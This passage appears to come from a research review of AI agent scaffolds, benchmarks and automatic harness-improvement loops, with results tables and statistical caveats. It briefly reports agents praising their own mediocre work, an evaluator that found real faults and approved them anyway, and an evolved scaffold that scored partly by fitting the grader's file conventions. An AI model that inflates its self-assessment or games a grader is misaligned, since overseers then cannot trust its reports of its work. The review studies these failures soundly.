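| Average over five models, Level 2 | ReAct | Planner, then executor | Planner, actor and rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | 22.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Working time (seconds) | 151 | 93 | 115 |
| Recovered after a tool error | 38% | 51% | 57% |

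Part of this difference is because the structured scaffolds answered more questions correctly in general. Counting crashes as failures, their average accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher than ReAct's, but their recovery rates were 13 to 19 points higher. The rest may be because a rater can detect a failed step and a written plan is still available after one, but there is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

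Extra structure did not always cost more. With Gemini, the planner-then-executor scaffold was the most accurate and cheapest option, at $0.23 per correct Level 2 answer. Adding a rater to Gemini's planner and actor brought the cost to $0.41 and lowered the score. Sonnet with three roles was the most expensive combination, at $1.20. Starace calculated these costs from token counts and did not check them against the bills.

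Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, the text that many current models write for themselves before they answer. A separate planning step probably adds less when the model already plans this way.

### Plans written as pseudocode

A plan in ordinary sentences can leave out what to do when a figure is missing, or which result a later step depends on. Pseudocode, an outline written in the style of a program, makes such things explicit. For the analyst's note, it might look like this:

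```
for each company in (Harrow, Pell):
    for each of the last three years:
        income, revenue = figures from the latest filing
        charges = one-off charges in that year's notes
        if a charge has no amount: label the margin "unadjusted"
        else: margin = (income + charges) / revenue
check: six margins, each with its page numbers
write the note
```

No computer runs this text. The model writes it, keeps it in its context and follows it, checking each result before it moves on.

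In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on SkillsBench tasks with the expert-written skills installed. The model solved 35% of the tasks when it used the skills directly and 45% when a prompt told it to turn them into pseudocode first. Training it on successful examples of such plans raised the score to 60%, and a further round of training with automatic grading raised it to 62%.

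The 10-point gain from the prompt alone is about nine tasks, which is probably more than chance, though Zhou and colleagues do not report repeated runs. They also did not compare pseudocode with a plan in ordinary prose, so the gain may come from having any plan, whatever its format. Xu and Wu's finding that the format of a skill made little difference is consistent with this. The prompt takes minutes to write, so it is worth trying for a company using a small model. A stronger model may work out the missing conditions without it.

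### What a controller adds

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, measured the effect of a controller by removing it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a scaffold for each task, and a weaker model then used it. They tested this on NewtonBench, in which an agent runs experiments on a simulated physical system and must submit the law that governs it. The task is scientific discovery, but like office work it involves gathering evidence, calculating and finishing within a budget, in this case ten tool calls per agent.

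The researchers kept the finished scaffolds and reran all 292 test tasks, first without the controller and then without the parts that managed memory and context.

| Model | Full scaffold | Without controller | Without memory and context parts | No added scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.8% | 55.5% | 66.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 63.7% | 58.9% | 59.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 39.4% |

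Gemini lost 13.4 points without the controller (interval 8.2 to 18.5). It then did no better than with no added scaffold, so the other parts apparently helped it little on their own. The other two models' losses were small enough to be due to chance. Removing memory and context management did not clearly change the score of any of the three models. But the agents were limited to twelve turns and had little to remember, so this result does not carry over to tasks that run for hours.

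In one successful attempt, Gemini had to find how a system's energy depends on displacement, and two of its calculations failed. The controller then withdrew the calculation tool, so the agent went back to the apparatus and took ten more measurements. With three tool calls left, the controller reminded it to finish, and it submitted the correct law. Much of the controller's benefit probably comes from preventing attempts that end without a valid answer, which are common on this benchmark. An agent with a generous budget of tool calls would need it less.

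Qian and colleagues also describe an office-style task in which Gemini had to compare old and new definitions of business metrics and produce four consistent files. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to check that every metric appeared exactly once, that the values matched their sources, and that the totals agreed across the files. The controller prompted the agent to run the check once all four files existed, blocked submission until the check passed, and required a new check after any edit. The agent scored full marks, while two attempts by agents without this support ran out of tokens or crashed before producing any files. The check found no errors in the successful attempt, so it helped by signalling that the work was finished. The program could check only whether the files agreed, not whether the agent had interpreted each change correctly.

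A controller can help even when it gives the agent no new information. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, studied agents in unfamiliar environments, mainly ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score combines the levels completed with how few actions the agent used, relative to people. Four versions of an agent played 25 games:

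- The plain version was told to continue until it had finished.
- The "stop-and-report" version had one different instruction, to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody answered the reports. A script just reminded the agent of its goal and told it to carry on.
- The third version added a script that restarted a level after the agent lost. The agent's instructions had already explained when to restart.
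- A specialised version, built for these games, also organised the agent's records by level and attempt and required it to keep a written account of the rules.

| Model and reasoning effort | Plain | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
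| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The order is the same in every row, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The more structured agents also used more tokens. Adding scripted restarts to the stop-and-report agent tripled its cost with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but raised it by only 5% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Rodionov could not separate the effect of better organisation from that of more computation.

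The stop-and-report instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, by up to 5 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Office tasks are probably closer to Terminal-Bench than to a game with hidden rules, so the instruction alone may do little for them. However, no one answered the agent's reports in these tests, and in an office a colleague could.

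### The "think" tool

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) described an aid for agents that act too quickly on new information. The model can call a tool named "think" and pass it some text. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the tool has no program behind it and only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning between actions. An agent handling a flight change could use it to list the airline's rules on baggage and refunds before it edits the booking.

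Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The agent passed 37.0% of the airline tasks without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that showed how to reason about airline requests. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the pass rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. The improvement persisted when the agent had to succeed in every one of up to five attempts. In a separate test on software bugs, the tool improved results by 1.6% on average.

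The 20-point airline gain came from combining the tool with a special prompt. Without the prompt, the tool helped much less, about as much as Claude's built-in reasoning before its reply. Anthropic did not test the prompt without the tool, so the prompt's examples of good reasoning, which were in effect a written procedure, may account for most of the gain. The retail gain amounts to about three of 115 tasks, which could easily be chance.

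In 2025, built-in reasoning took place before the model's first action, and the "think" tool let the model reason after each tool result. That December, Anthropic added a note to its article on the tool, recommending built-in reasoning instead in most cases because it had improved and was better integrated. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, its models since Claude 4.6 decide when and how much to reason, including between tool calls, and the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, always reason. The "think" tool therefore duplicates what these models already do. The advice to show the model examples of good reasoning about a complicated policy may well still be useful.

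### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes the same thing happening to parts of a much larger scaffold. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, wanted Claude to work for hours without help and build a complete application from a request of one to four sentences. The scaffold had three agents, each meant to prevent a failure seen in earlier attempts.

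The planner turned the request into a full specification, because an agent that started building immediately attempted too little. It described the features and the broad design but left out technical details, since a mistake there would spread through everything built on it. The builder then worked in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on how to test the result, and one sprint had 27 tests. The evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and graded it on four criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of them, the sprint failed and the builder received a list of faults.

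The evaluator existed because agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Separating the two roles did not solve this at once. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, found where its judgement was wrong, and rewrote its instructions. A company that adds a checker should expect to tune it in a similar way, because an untuned one may approve almost anything.

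Rajasekaran had Claude Opus 4.5 build a program for making simple video games, once as a single agent and once with the full scaffold. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The games made with the scaffold's program were playable, though their physics was imperfect. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much.

Newer models made some parts of the scaffold unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so an earlier scaffold regularly cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6 he also dropped the sprints, because the model could build for over two hours without them. The evaluator then checked the work only at the end instead of after every feature. He kept the planner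 because the builder still attempted too little without it.

The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense on parts that Opus 4.6 could build reliably, but it still found gaps in harder parts. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, for example, it found that the record button did not record and that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

This evidence is much weaker than a controlled experiment. Rajasekaran judged single runs of a few requests by eye, and the applications were software, not professional documents. The method of simplifying the scaffold is still worth copying. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse without showing which part had mattered, so Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a general reason to simplify this way, because scaffolds contain assumptions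 about what a model can't do, and those assumptions go out of date.

### When more structure hurts

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested how much process to put in an agent's instructions. Six models attempted 24 small tasks on a set of twelve files. The tasks included correcting a configuration file and reporting a value in JSON, a strict machine-readable format. Each model did every task with three versions of the instructions, for 432 runs in all. The light version gave a role and the task. The balanced version added four steps (plan, execute, check, respond) and a list of files the agent could change. The strict version had six stages, success criteria and a description of how the grader would verify the result.

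| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion parameters | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

No version was best for every model. Gemini solved nine fewer tasks with the balanced instructions than with the light ones. All 18 of its failures under the two longer versions were format errors, and it still passed every task that involved only editing or repairing a file. Cho suggests that instructions to plan, check and report lead the model to describe its work in prose when the task requires bare JSON. A program that accepts only JSON then rejects an answer that may well be right.

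Such failures are fairly easy to prevent. Cho recommends putting the output format last, separate from the process instructions. Software can also extract the JSON from a longer reply, or a provider's setting can force replies into a given format.

The smallest Qwen model had the opposite problem. With the light instructions, most of its failures came from changing the wrong file. A list of permitted files and a short process helped it a great deal, but the strict version overwhelmed it. Its context window in the test was only 4,096 tokens, so the longer instructions may also have left it too little room.

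Each cell in the table is a single run of 24 tasks, so one task is worth 4.2 points. If chance variation is as large as Liu and Han found, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points. Gemini's drop of 37.5 points is far larger than that, but the reasoning model's gain of 4.2 points from light to strict instructions is only one task. Cho proposes different instructions for different classes of model, such as strict ones for models that reason at length. This is a guess to test, because most classes contain only one model and Cho distinguished chat from reasoning models after seeing the results. The study also varied only the text of the instructions, so it did not test controllers, which enforce an order of steps in software.

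Newer models seem to need fewer instructions of this kind. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Many of the old rules guarded against mistakes by earlier models, such as writing too many comments in code. These rules were wrong for some users, and they sometimes contradicted a skill or the user's request, so the model had to work out which to follow. Anthropic replaced the rule about comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

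Anthropic doesn't report the size of those evaluations, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Coding tests also can't show whether a bank's agent still needs its rule about customer consent. A rule that prevents a rare but serious mistake will look useless in most tests, so an engineer who wants to remove it should first write tasks in which breaking it would matter.

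## Improving an agent by practice on simulated tasks

Rajasekaran improved a scaffold by reading its logs, removing one part at a time and checking the effect. A language model can do much of this work. With a set of simulated tasks and a grader, it can read the failures, write a change to the scaffold, test it and repeat the process dozens of times. Because the agent's model stays the same, a company can use this method even with a model it only rents, and an engineer can read and undo every change.

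The other way to use practice is to train the model itself, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The company needs a model whose weights it can change, usually an open one, and engineers can't read the changed weights as they would an edited instruction. But a trained model may need less text and software around it on each task.

### A loop that edits the scaffold

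The loop needs three separate groups of tasks: training tasks, gate tasks and held-out tasks.

1. Run the current agent on the training tasks and save the trajectories.
2. Have a strong model read the failed trajectories and look for causes.
3. Have it propose an edit to the scaffold, such as a new check or a clearer error message.
4. Rerun the failed tasks with the edit, and discard the edit if it repairs too few of them.
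5. Run the gate tasks, and keep the edit only if the score there holds up.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then run the final scaffold once on the held-out tasks and report that score.

The gate is meant to catch edits that are too specific. For example, an edit that adds $50 million to every retailer's operating income would correct the answer to the question about Pell's store closures but make most other answers wrong.

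Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, write the agent as *h*(*x*; *M*, *T*), where *x* is the task, *M* the model, *T* the tools and *h* the scaffold's code. Only *h* changes. If SR_G(*h*) is the success rate on the gate tasks, the new scaffold replaces the last accepted one when

SR_G(*h*_new) ≥ SR_G(*h*_accepted).

If a new version is not accepted, the software restores the last accepted version, undoing every edit since the last check. Li and colleagues used 200 training tasks, 50 gate tasks and 50 held-out tasks for each benchmark. They started from a scaffold that could call the model and the tools but had no strategy for using them. The strong model worked on several failures at once. It could change only code that had run during those failures, and it could not write answers into the code.

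The tests covered tasks on copies of websites and web research on a fixed set of documents, and compared the results with those of an ordinary agent loop. The table shows success on the held-out tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Model running the agent | Ordinary loop | Grown scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% |
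| Website tasks | GPT-OSS-120B | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% |

The grown scaffolds also made 76% to 92% fewer model calls, because code made routine decisions such as when to search again. On the website tasks, the smallest model did as well as the largest, presumably because code handled most of the steps. The loop had written separate routines for the shopping, forum and map sites. The held-out tasks used the same kinds of site, so the test does not show how well the routines would work on an unfamiliar kind. The cost comparison also excludes the expense of running the strong model during the search.

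Li and colleagues then removed parts of the loop, using GPT-OSS-20B on web research and ten rounds of editing. The full method reached a 36% success rate. Success fell to 28% when the strong model saw one failure at a time, to 22% without the gate, and to 18% when it could rewrite the whole program freely. Without the gate, success on the gate tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16% as later edits broke earlier ones. Each version ran once on 50 tasks, so the 8-point difference between the full method and the one-failure version is four tasks and could be chance.

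A gate of 50 tasks can also let harmful edits through. Given the 13% chance variation that Liu and Han found, the difference between two gate scores has a standard error of about 5 points. An edit that lowers the true success rate by 5 points would still pass about one time in five.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

The legal AI company Harvey publishes the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of 1,251 simulated legal matters. The agent gets a closed folder of contracts, emails, spreadsheets or slides and must write a document such as a due-diligence memo or a marked-up contract. A judge model checks the result against a long rubric, and the agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. If a task has 63 criteria, about the average in the test below, an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would complete the task only 4% of the time.

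Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) collects scores from around mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 13.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.4% and GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%. Several other models completed none.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, took one model that completed none, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its scaffold. In each round, Opus copied the best scaffold so far and added one new mechanism. Ordinary software then ran the result three times on each of 24 development tasks and scored it as

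score = share of criteria met + 0.5 × share of tasks completed − 0.005 × millions of tokens used.

The new scaffold replaced the old one only if it scored at least one point higher. The software also rejected any round in which Opus had read the 100 held-out tasks.

| | Original scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks: criteria met | 63.1% | 83.3% |
| Development tasks: tasks completed | 0% | 4.2% |
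| Held-out tasks: criteria met | 63.4% | 80.1% |
| Held-out tasks: tasks completed | 0% | 5.0% |

The gain in criteria was 20.2 points on the development tasks and 16.7 on the held-out ones. A smaller held-out gain is expected, because the same 24 development tasks both suggested the edits and decided which to keep. The one-point margin for keeping an edit is also small. Hugging Face estimates the noise in each averaged score at 0.8 points, so the noise in a difference is about 1.1, and an edit that did nothing would still pass roughly one time in five. An earlier margin of three points, however, had blocked real gains of 1.5 to 1.8 points that could add up over several rounds.

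Hugging Face places the improved model between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on completed tasks. This ranking means little because the improved model completed only five of 100 tasks, and the other models' scores do not come from those 100 tasks. The rise in criteria met is much firmer evidence of improvement.

Most of the improvement came from handling files properly, and five of the six best scaffolds relied on new code rather than new instructions. The largest gain on the development tasks, from 72.8% to 79.2%, came from a mechanism that put finished documents where the judge looks for them. Another proposed edit fixed a problem with long documents. The model could not write a whole agreement in one message, so it wrote the text in pieces, but each piece overwrote the one before and only the last survived. The edit added a short program that rebuilt the document from the saved messages, which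 raised the score on a draft compliance manual from 46.5% to 92.1% without using the model again.

Part of the gain reflects the grader's conventions. A client would care about a truncated agreement, but a misnamed memo is a smaller fault because a colleague would probably find it. The remaining errors are harder to fix with code. On one tax task, the agent missed about 30 of 107 criteria in every attempt, mostly on detailed calculations and precise citations.

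The improvements transferred unevenly to other models. A scaffold from the middle of the search raised the held-out task score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, by 14.4 points, but raised that of Nemotron-3 Ultra, an Nvidia model, by only 0.4. The code that repaired malformed tool requests helped Nemotron, but the instructions written for DeepSeek hurt its performance on tasks it could already finish. A company that changes models should therefore keep the code and retest the instructions.

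Running one scaffold on the development tasks cost about as much as a full test, roughly $120 to $160, so the 22 rounds would have cost about $3,000, not counting the Opus subscription. Faults in the measuring software also distorted some scores. Nemotron first scored about 1 out of 100 because the software did not retry after a server error, and a worse scaffold won its comparison because the software had scored the other one with an old formula.

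### Scientific records and customer service

*Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes Beaver, a scaffold for turning published drug trials into database records. The agent reads a paper on Alzheimer's disease and fills in 20 fields per row, such as the treatment, the outcome measured, its unit and its value. The score is the average agreement with rows that professional curators extracted, and missing rows lower it.

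People designed the starting scaffold, which splits the work into four stages and gives the agent tools for reading tables and charts. The automatic loop then finds the weakest stage, tries up to ten edits to it, and keeps those that help. After 34 rounds, Beaver scored 81.0. GitHub's Copilot CLI, the agent inside Beaver, scored 57.4 by itself with the same model, GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's Codex scored 58.6.

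| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 81.0 |
| Without a record of where each value came from | 70.7 |
| Without the tools for tables and charts | 66.1 |
| Without the four stages | 60.5 |

Automatic editing achieved little without the human design. The version with no stages used about 700 million tokens over the same 34 rounds and ended only 3 points above the plain agent. The stages allowed the loop to identify which part of the work was failing. The records of sources did not count towards the score, so they probably helped by making errors easier to trace during the search.

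The loop practised on eight of the 23 papers in the final test, so its score of 81.0 is not a held-out result. If every paper counted equally and those eight had scored 100, the other 15 would still have averaged about 71, well above Codex. This is only a rough check, because the score gives more weight to papers with more rows.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver*, let an agent learn as it works through customer-service tasks. The tools and basic instructions stay fixed. After each task, the software reads the grader's verdict and writes two kinds of notes: a description of what went wrong and how to recover, and a link in a map of the procedure. In one case, the agent kept concluding that it should transfer a customer to a person but never called the transfer tool. The software noted the missing call. On the next pass, the agent found the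 note and made the transfer.

An ordinary agent loop running GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the airline, retail and telephone tasks in τ²-Bench. With the same model, an agent that reflected on each failure and could try a task up to three times passed 73.0%, and Living-Harness, also with up to three tries, passed 83.1%.

The comparison favors Living-Harness because the agent went through the tasks three times. Its map of retail procedures grew by 456 links on every pass, four for each of the 114 tasks, so each pass apparently repeated the same tasks. After the first pass, the weighted average was 71.9%, about the same as for the agent with only retries. The later gains therefore show that the notes help with tasks the agent has already attempted. The 83.1% figure also uses the airline score from the second pass, which was higher than that from the third.

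Du and colleagues did not test new families of tasks, and the software cannot undo a bad note after accepting it. Retries are also unrealistic in this job, since a company cannot replay a customer's call after the agent mishandles it.

### Models against human engineers

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well nine models could improve a scaffold that a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used to do tasks. Each of the nine started from a minimal scaffold with only a command line and could run 160 validation tasks up to 20 times. Huang and colleagues then tested the resulting scaffolds on 448 held-out tasks. For comparison, they also ran scaffolds that people had built for each kind of work. The office tasks came from GDPval and APEX-Agents.

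| Kind of task | Starting scaffold | Best model-built scaffold | Human-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office | 38.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General assistance | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Search improved so much because the starting scaffold had no web tools and the models built some. In office work, the nine scaffolds changed the score by between −0.6 and +3.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold tracked evidence by file, page and spreadsheet cell, recalculated key figures, and reopened finished documents to inspect them. These sensible steps added only 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that office tasks need specialised workflows that the models struggled to discover. In general assistance, the lead for model-built scaffolding is two tasks out of 64.

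The gain on office tasks depended on which model used the scaffold. Two model-built scaffolds raised the office score of the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 14.2 to 33.0 and 34.0, and that of the stronger GLM-5.2 from 40.2 to about 45. One of these scaffolds also lowered GLM-5.2's score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9, even though the model that built it had tested its edits on validation tasks throughout.

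Each search ran only once, and the choice of tasks favours scaffold engineering. Huang and colleagues first ran 12 scaffolds on the candidate tasks and kept only the tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher. This removed 133 of 421 candidates from APEX-Agents and 95 of 215 from GDPval. The gains would probably be even smaller on an ordinary mix of office tasks.

### Training the model by imitation and reinforcement

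In imitation learning, engineers collect successful attempts and train the model to be more likely to take the same steps. This works well when good examples are available, but the examples contain few mistakes, so the model gets little practice at recovering from its own.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself and a grader scores each attempt. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, runs several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The environment has to respond to whatever the model tries, so this kind of training needs a simulated workplace.

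Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used language models to simulate the workplace. Their system, Simia, starts with a small set of real trajectories. GPT-5 and o4-mini read one trajectory, the tool descriptions and the rules, then write a complete new trajectory, including the customer's messages and the tools' responses. Software repairs formatting errors and discards trajectories that use nonexistent tools. This expanded about 5,000 customer-service examples to 90,000 and 76 office examples to 30,000. For reinforcement learning, o4-mini simulated the environment turn by turn, then judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

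The table gives average success on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench and on OfficeBench, which tests work across email, calendars and documents.

| Model and test | Before training | Imitation, original examples | Imitation, simulated examples | Followed by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, customer service | 23.8% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, customer service | 14.7% | 30.4% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
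| Qwen2.5-7B, office | 19.2% | 25.9% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

Most of the gain came from imitating examples, and much of that came from having more of them. In equal numbers, simulated examples worked about as well as the original ones on office tasks and better on customer service. The models are small and now old. The largest one trained this way, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 58.9% on customer service, below the 63.2% of o4-mini, one of the two models that generated its training examples.

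On the office tasks, reinforcement learning worked slightly better in the simulated environment than in the real benchmark software, at 64.7% against 60.8% for tasks with two applications and 34.5% against 28.6% for tasks with three. The simulator's more specific feedback may explain the difference. When the agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator's message gave the reason, an overlap with a lunch break. But the percentages are consistent with only about 50 test tasks per group, so each gap would be two or three tasks.

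In one of Simia's examples, the simulator makes up a customer's email address, street address and loyalty status. Such details probably do little harm when the model is learning how to use a tool, but they would matter more if the model learned the company's facts or rules from them.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, used a more controlled design. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Salesforce Koa*, trained the open model Nemotron-3-Super-120B by reinforcement learning. Salesforce's customers already write specifications for their agents, which list the topics, the tools for each topic and the procedures to follow. Software turned such specifications into practice conversations with different scenarios and customer personalities. A smaller model, which did not change during training, played the customer, produced most of the tools' responses and judged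 the result. For each conversation, the reward was

reward = questions resolved / questions asked,

or zero if the agent made the same tool call twice in a row. Where the answer depended on a customer's own data, the judge counted the question as resolved only if the agent had obtained the data through a successful tool call.

The first stage of Koa's training used public and invented workplaces, such as a property business and a healthcare office, and the second used Salesforce's own specifications. On CRMAgentBench, a set of 97 simulated tasks in customer service, retail, sales, marketing and field repair, the base model completed 79% and Koa 87%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91%. Koa's gain over the base model is about eight tasks, roughly twice the standard error if 13% of outcomes change between runs.

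Koa also became worse at recognising when none of its tools applies. On the part of a public tool-use test that measures this, it scored 63.8%, compared with 71.7% for the base model. Most of the drop came with the second stage of training. Rewarding a model for answering through tools may make it too ready to use them, so a company should include requests that the agent ought to decline or answer directly.

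Chen and colleagues also tried imitation learning on the same base model. It raised the score on a single-turn Salesforce test from 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.86 for reinforcement learning. On multi-turn tasks, imitation learning lowered the score from 54.1% to 53.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5%. They chose reinforcement learning because their customers' work takes several turns. The base model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result may differ for other models.

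### Hints that disappear after training

Reinforcement learning by group comparison has a weakness on hard tasks. If all the attempts in a group fail, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. Suppose a group has *G* attempts and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

*u*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*.

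If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of including both a success and a failure. If a hint in the prompt raises the chance of success to 30%, that figure becomes 94%, so the model learns something from nearly every group. A hint that makes every attempt succeed is as useless as no hint, because the model has no failures to compare with the successes.

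*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of hints. A second model, the teacher, regularly reviews the trainee's recent attempts and writes general strategies for classes of tasks and specific hints for single tasks that the trainee keeps failing. Before using a new general strategy, the teacher tests it on separate tasks against the old strategy and against no strategy. It also weakens or withdraws the hints as the trainee improves, and the final evaluation uses no hints. These temporary hints are scaffolds in the older educational sense of support that a teacher removes once the learner can manage alone.

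Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised success by 7.2 points in the household-chores game ALFWorld, by 4.0 points on questions that require searching, and by up to 2 points in mathematics. Without testing the strategies, ALFWorld success was 14.1 points lower, about 7 points below training with no hints. Using a published set of skills as fixed hints throughout was also worse than using no hints, by 8.1 points.

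Zhang and colleagues did not test office, legal or medical work. A firm's procedures could serve as hints in the same way, and the trained model would need fewer instructions on each task. But a procedure that changes every year is probably better kept in a skill, which someone can edit in minutes.

### From simulated to real work

Held-out tasks show whether an improvement carries over to new tasks in the same simulation. They usually have the same grader, file conventions and simulated people as the practice tasks, so they cannot show whether an agent has adapted to those. For example, Hugging Face's scaffold learned where one benchmark's judge looks for files, and it also got credit for this on the held-out tasks.

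The most direct evidence on real work comes from Koa. Besides the simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues used an internal benchmark of human-labelled production tool calls, which appears to reflect how Salesforce's customers use its agents. The table shows how often each version chose the right tool and filled in its inputs correctly.

| Version | Labelled by people | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
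| Base model | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| After training on public and invented workplaces | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| After further training on Salesforce's specifications | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| Compressed for production | 84.8% | 84.7% |

Practice on public and invented workplaces barely helped, while practice on the company's own specifications added 1.7 points. The scores move in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests the test had roughly 350 labelled examples. Practice on the company's specifications would then account for six more correct calls, and the whole process for ten. Compression, which is meant to make the model cheaper to run, added 0.6 points by itself, so changes of that size are probably noise. The gain on real work was therefore small, and much smaller than the 8-point gain in simulation, although the real-work test scores single tool calls and the simulation scores whole conversations.

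In Agent Hospital, an earlier example from medicine that researchers at Tsinghua University described in 2024, language models played the patients, nurses and doctors. The doctor agents kept records of successful cases and drew lessons from failed ones, without any change to the underlying model. After about ten thousand simulated patients, they correctly answered 93.06% of a set of licensing-exam questions on respiratory diseases. This showed that the lessons were useful outside the simulation, but it is not evidence about the treatment of real patients, because exam questions list findings that a doctor would have to discover by asking questions and ordering tests.

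Nobody has measured whether the other systems' improvements carry over to live work. Hugging Face did not have lawyers use the improved legal agent, and Du and colleagues tested Living-Harness only with simulated customers. The Simia paper warns that its simulator may differ from real deployments in ways that bias the training. Even for Koa, Chen and colleagues do not report whether more customers got their problems solved.

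A company can make this measurement itself by giving the old and new agents the same cases, with any live actions switched off, and having staff grade the results without knowing which agent produced them. The cases should be more recent than anything the agent practised on. If the gain is much smaller than in simulation, the cases that improved only in simulation are worth reading first, because they may show which feature of the simulated workplace the agent had learned to rely on.

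## How much the scaffold matters compared with the model

A company that wants a better agent can change the model or the scaffold, but it usually can't test every combination. Studies comparing the two on the same tasks seem to conflict. One analysis found that scaffolds explained more of the differences in performance than models did, while another attributed only 0.3% of the variation to the scaffold. Much of the conflict comes from how the studies measured the effect and which scaffolds they compared.

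### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. For most benchmarks they used a specialist scaffold that other researchers had designed for that kind of task. On three benchmarks they also ran a generalist scaffold, which is the same for every kind of task.

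One study compared specialist and generalist scaffolds directly on a small set of software bugs and on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce a research paper's results from its code. With the same model in both, the specialist scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the generalist was cheaper in 20 of 24. Setting a model to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

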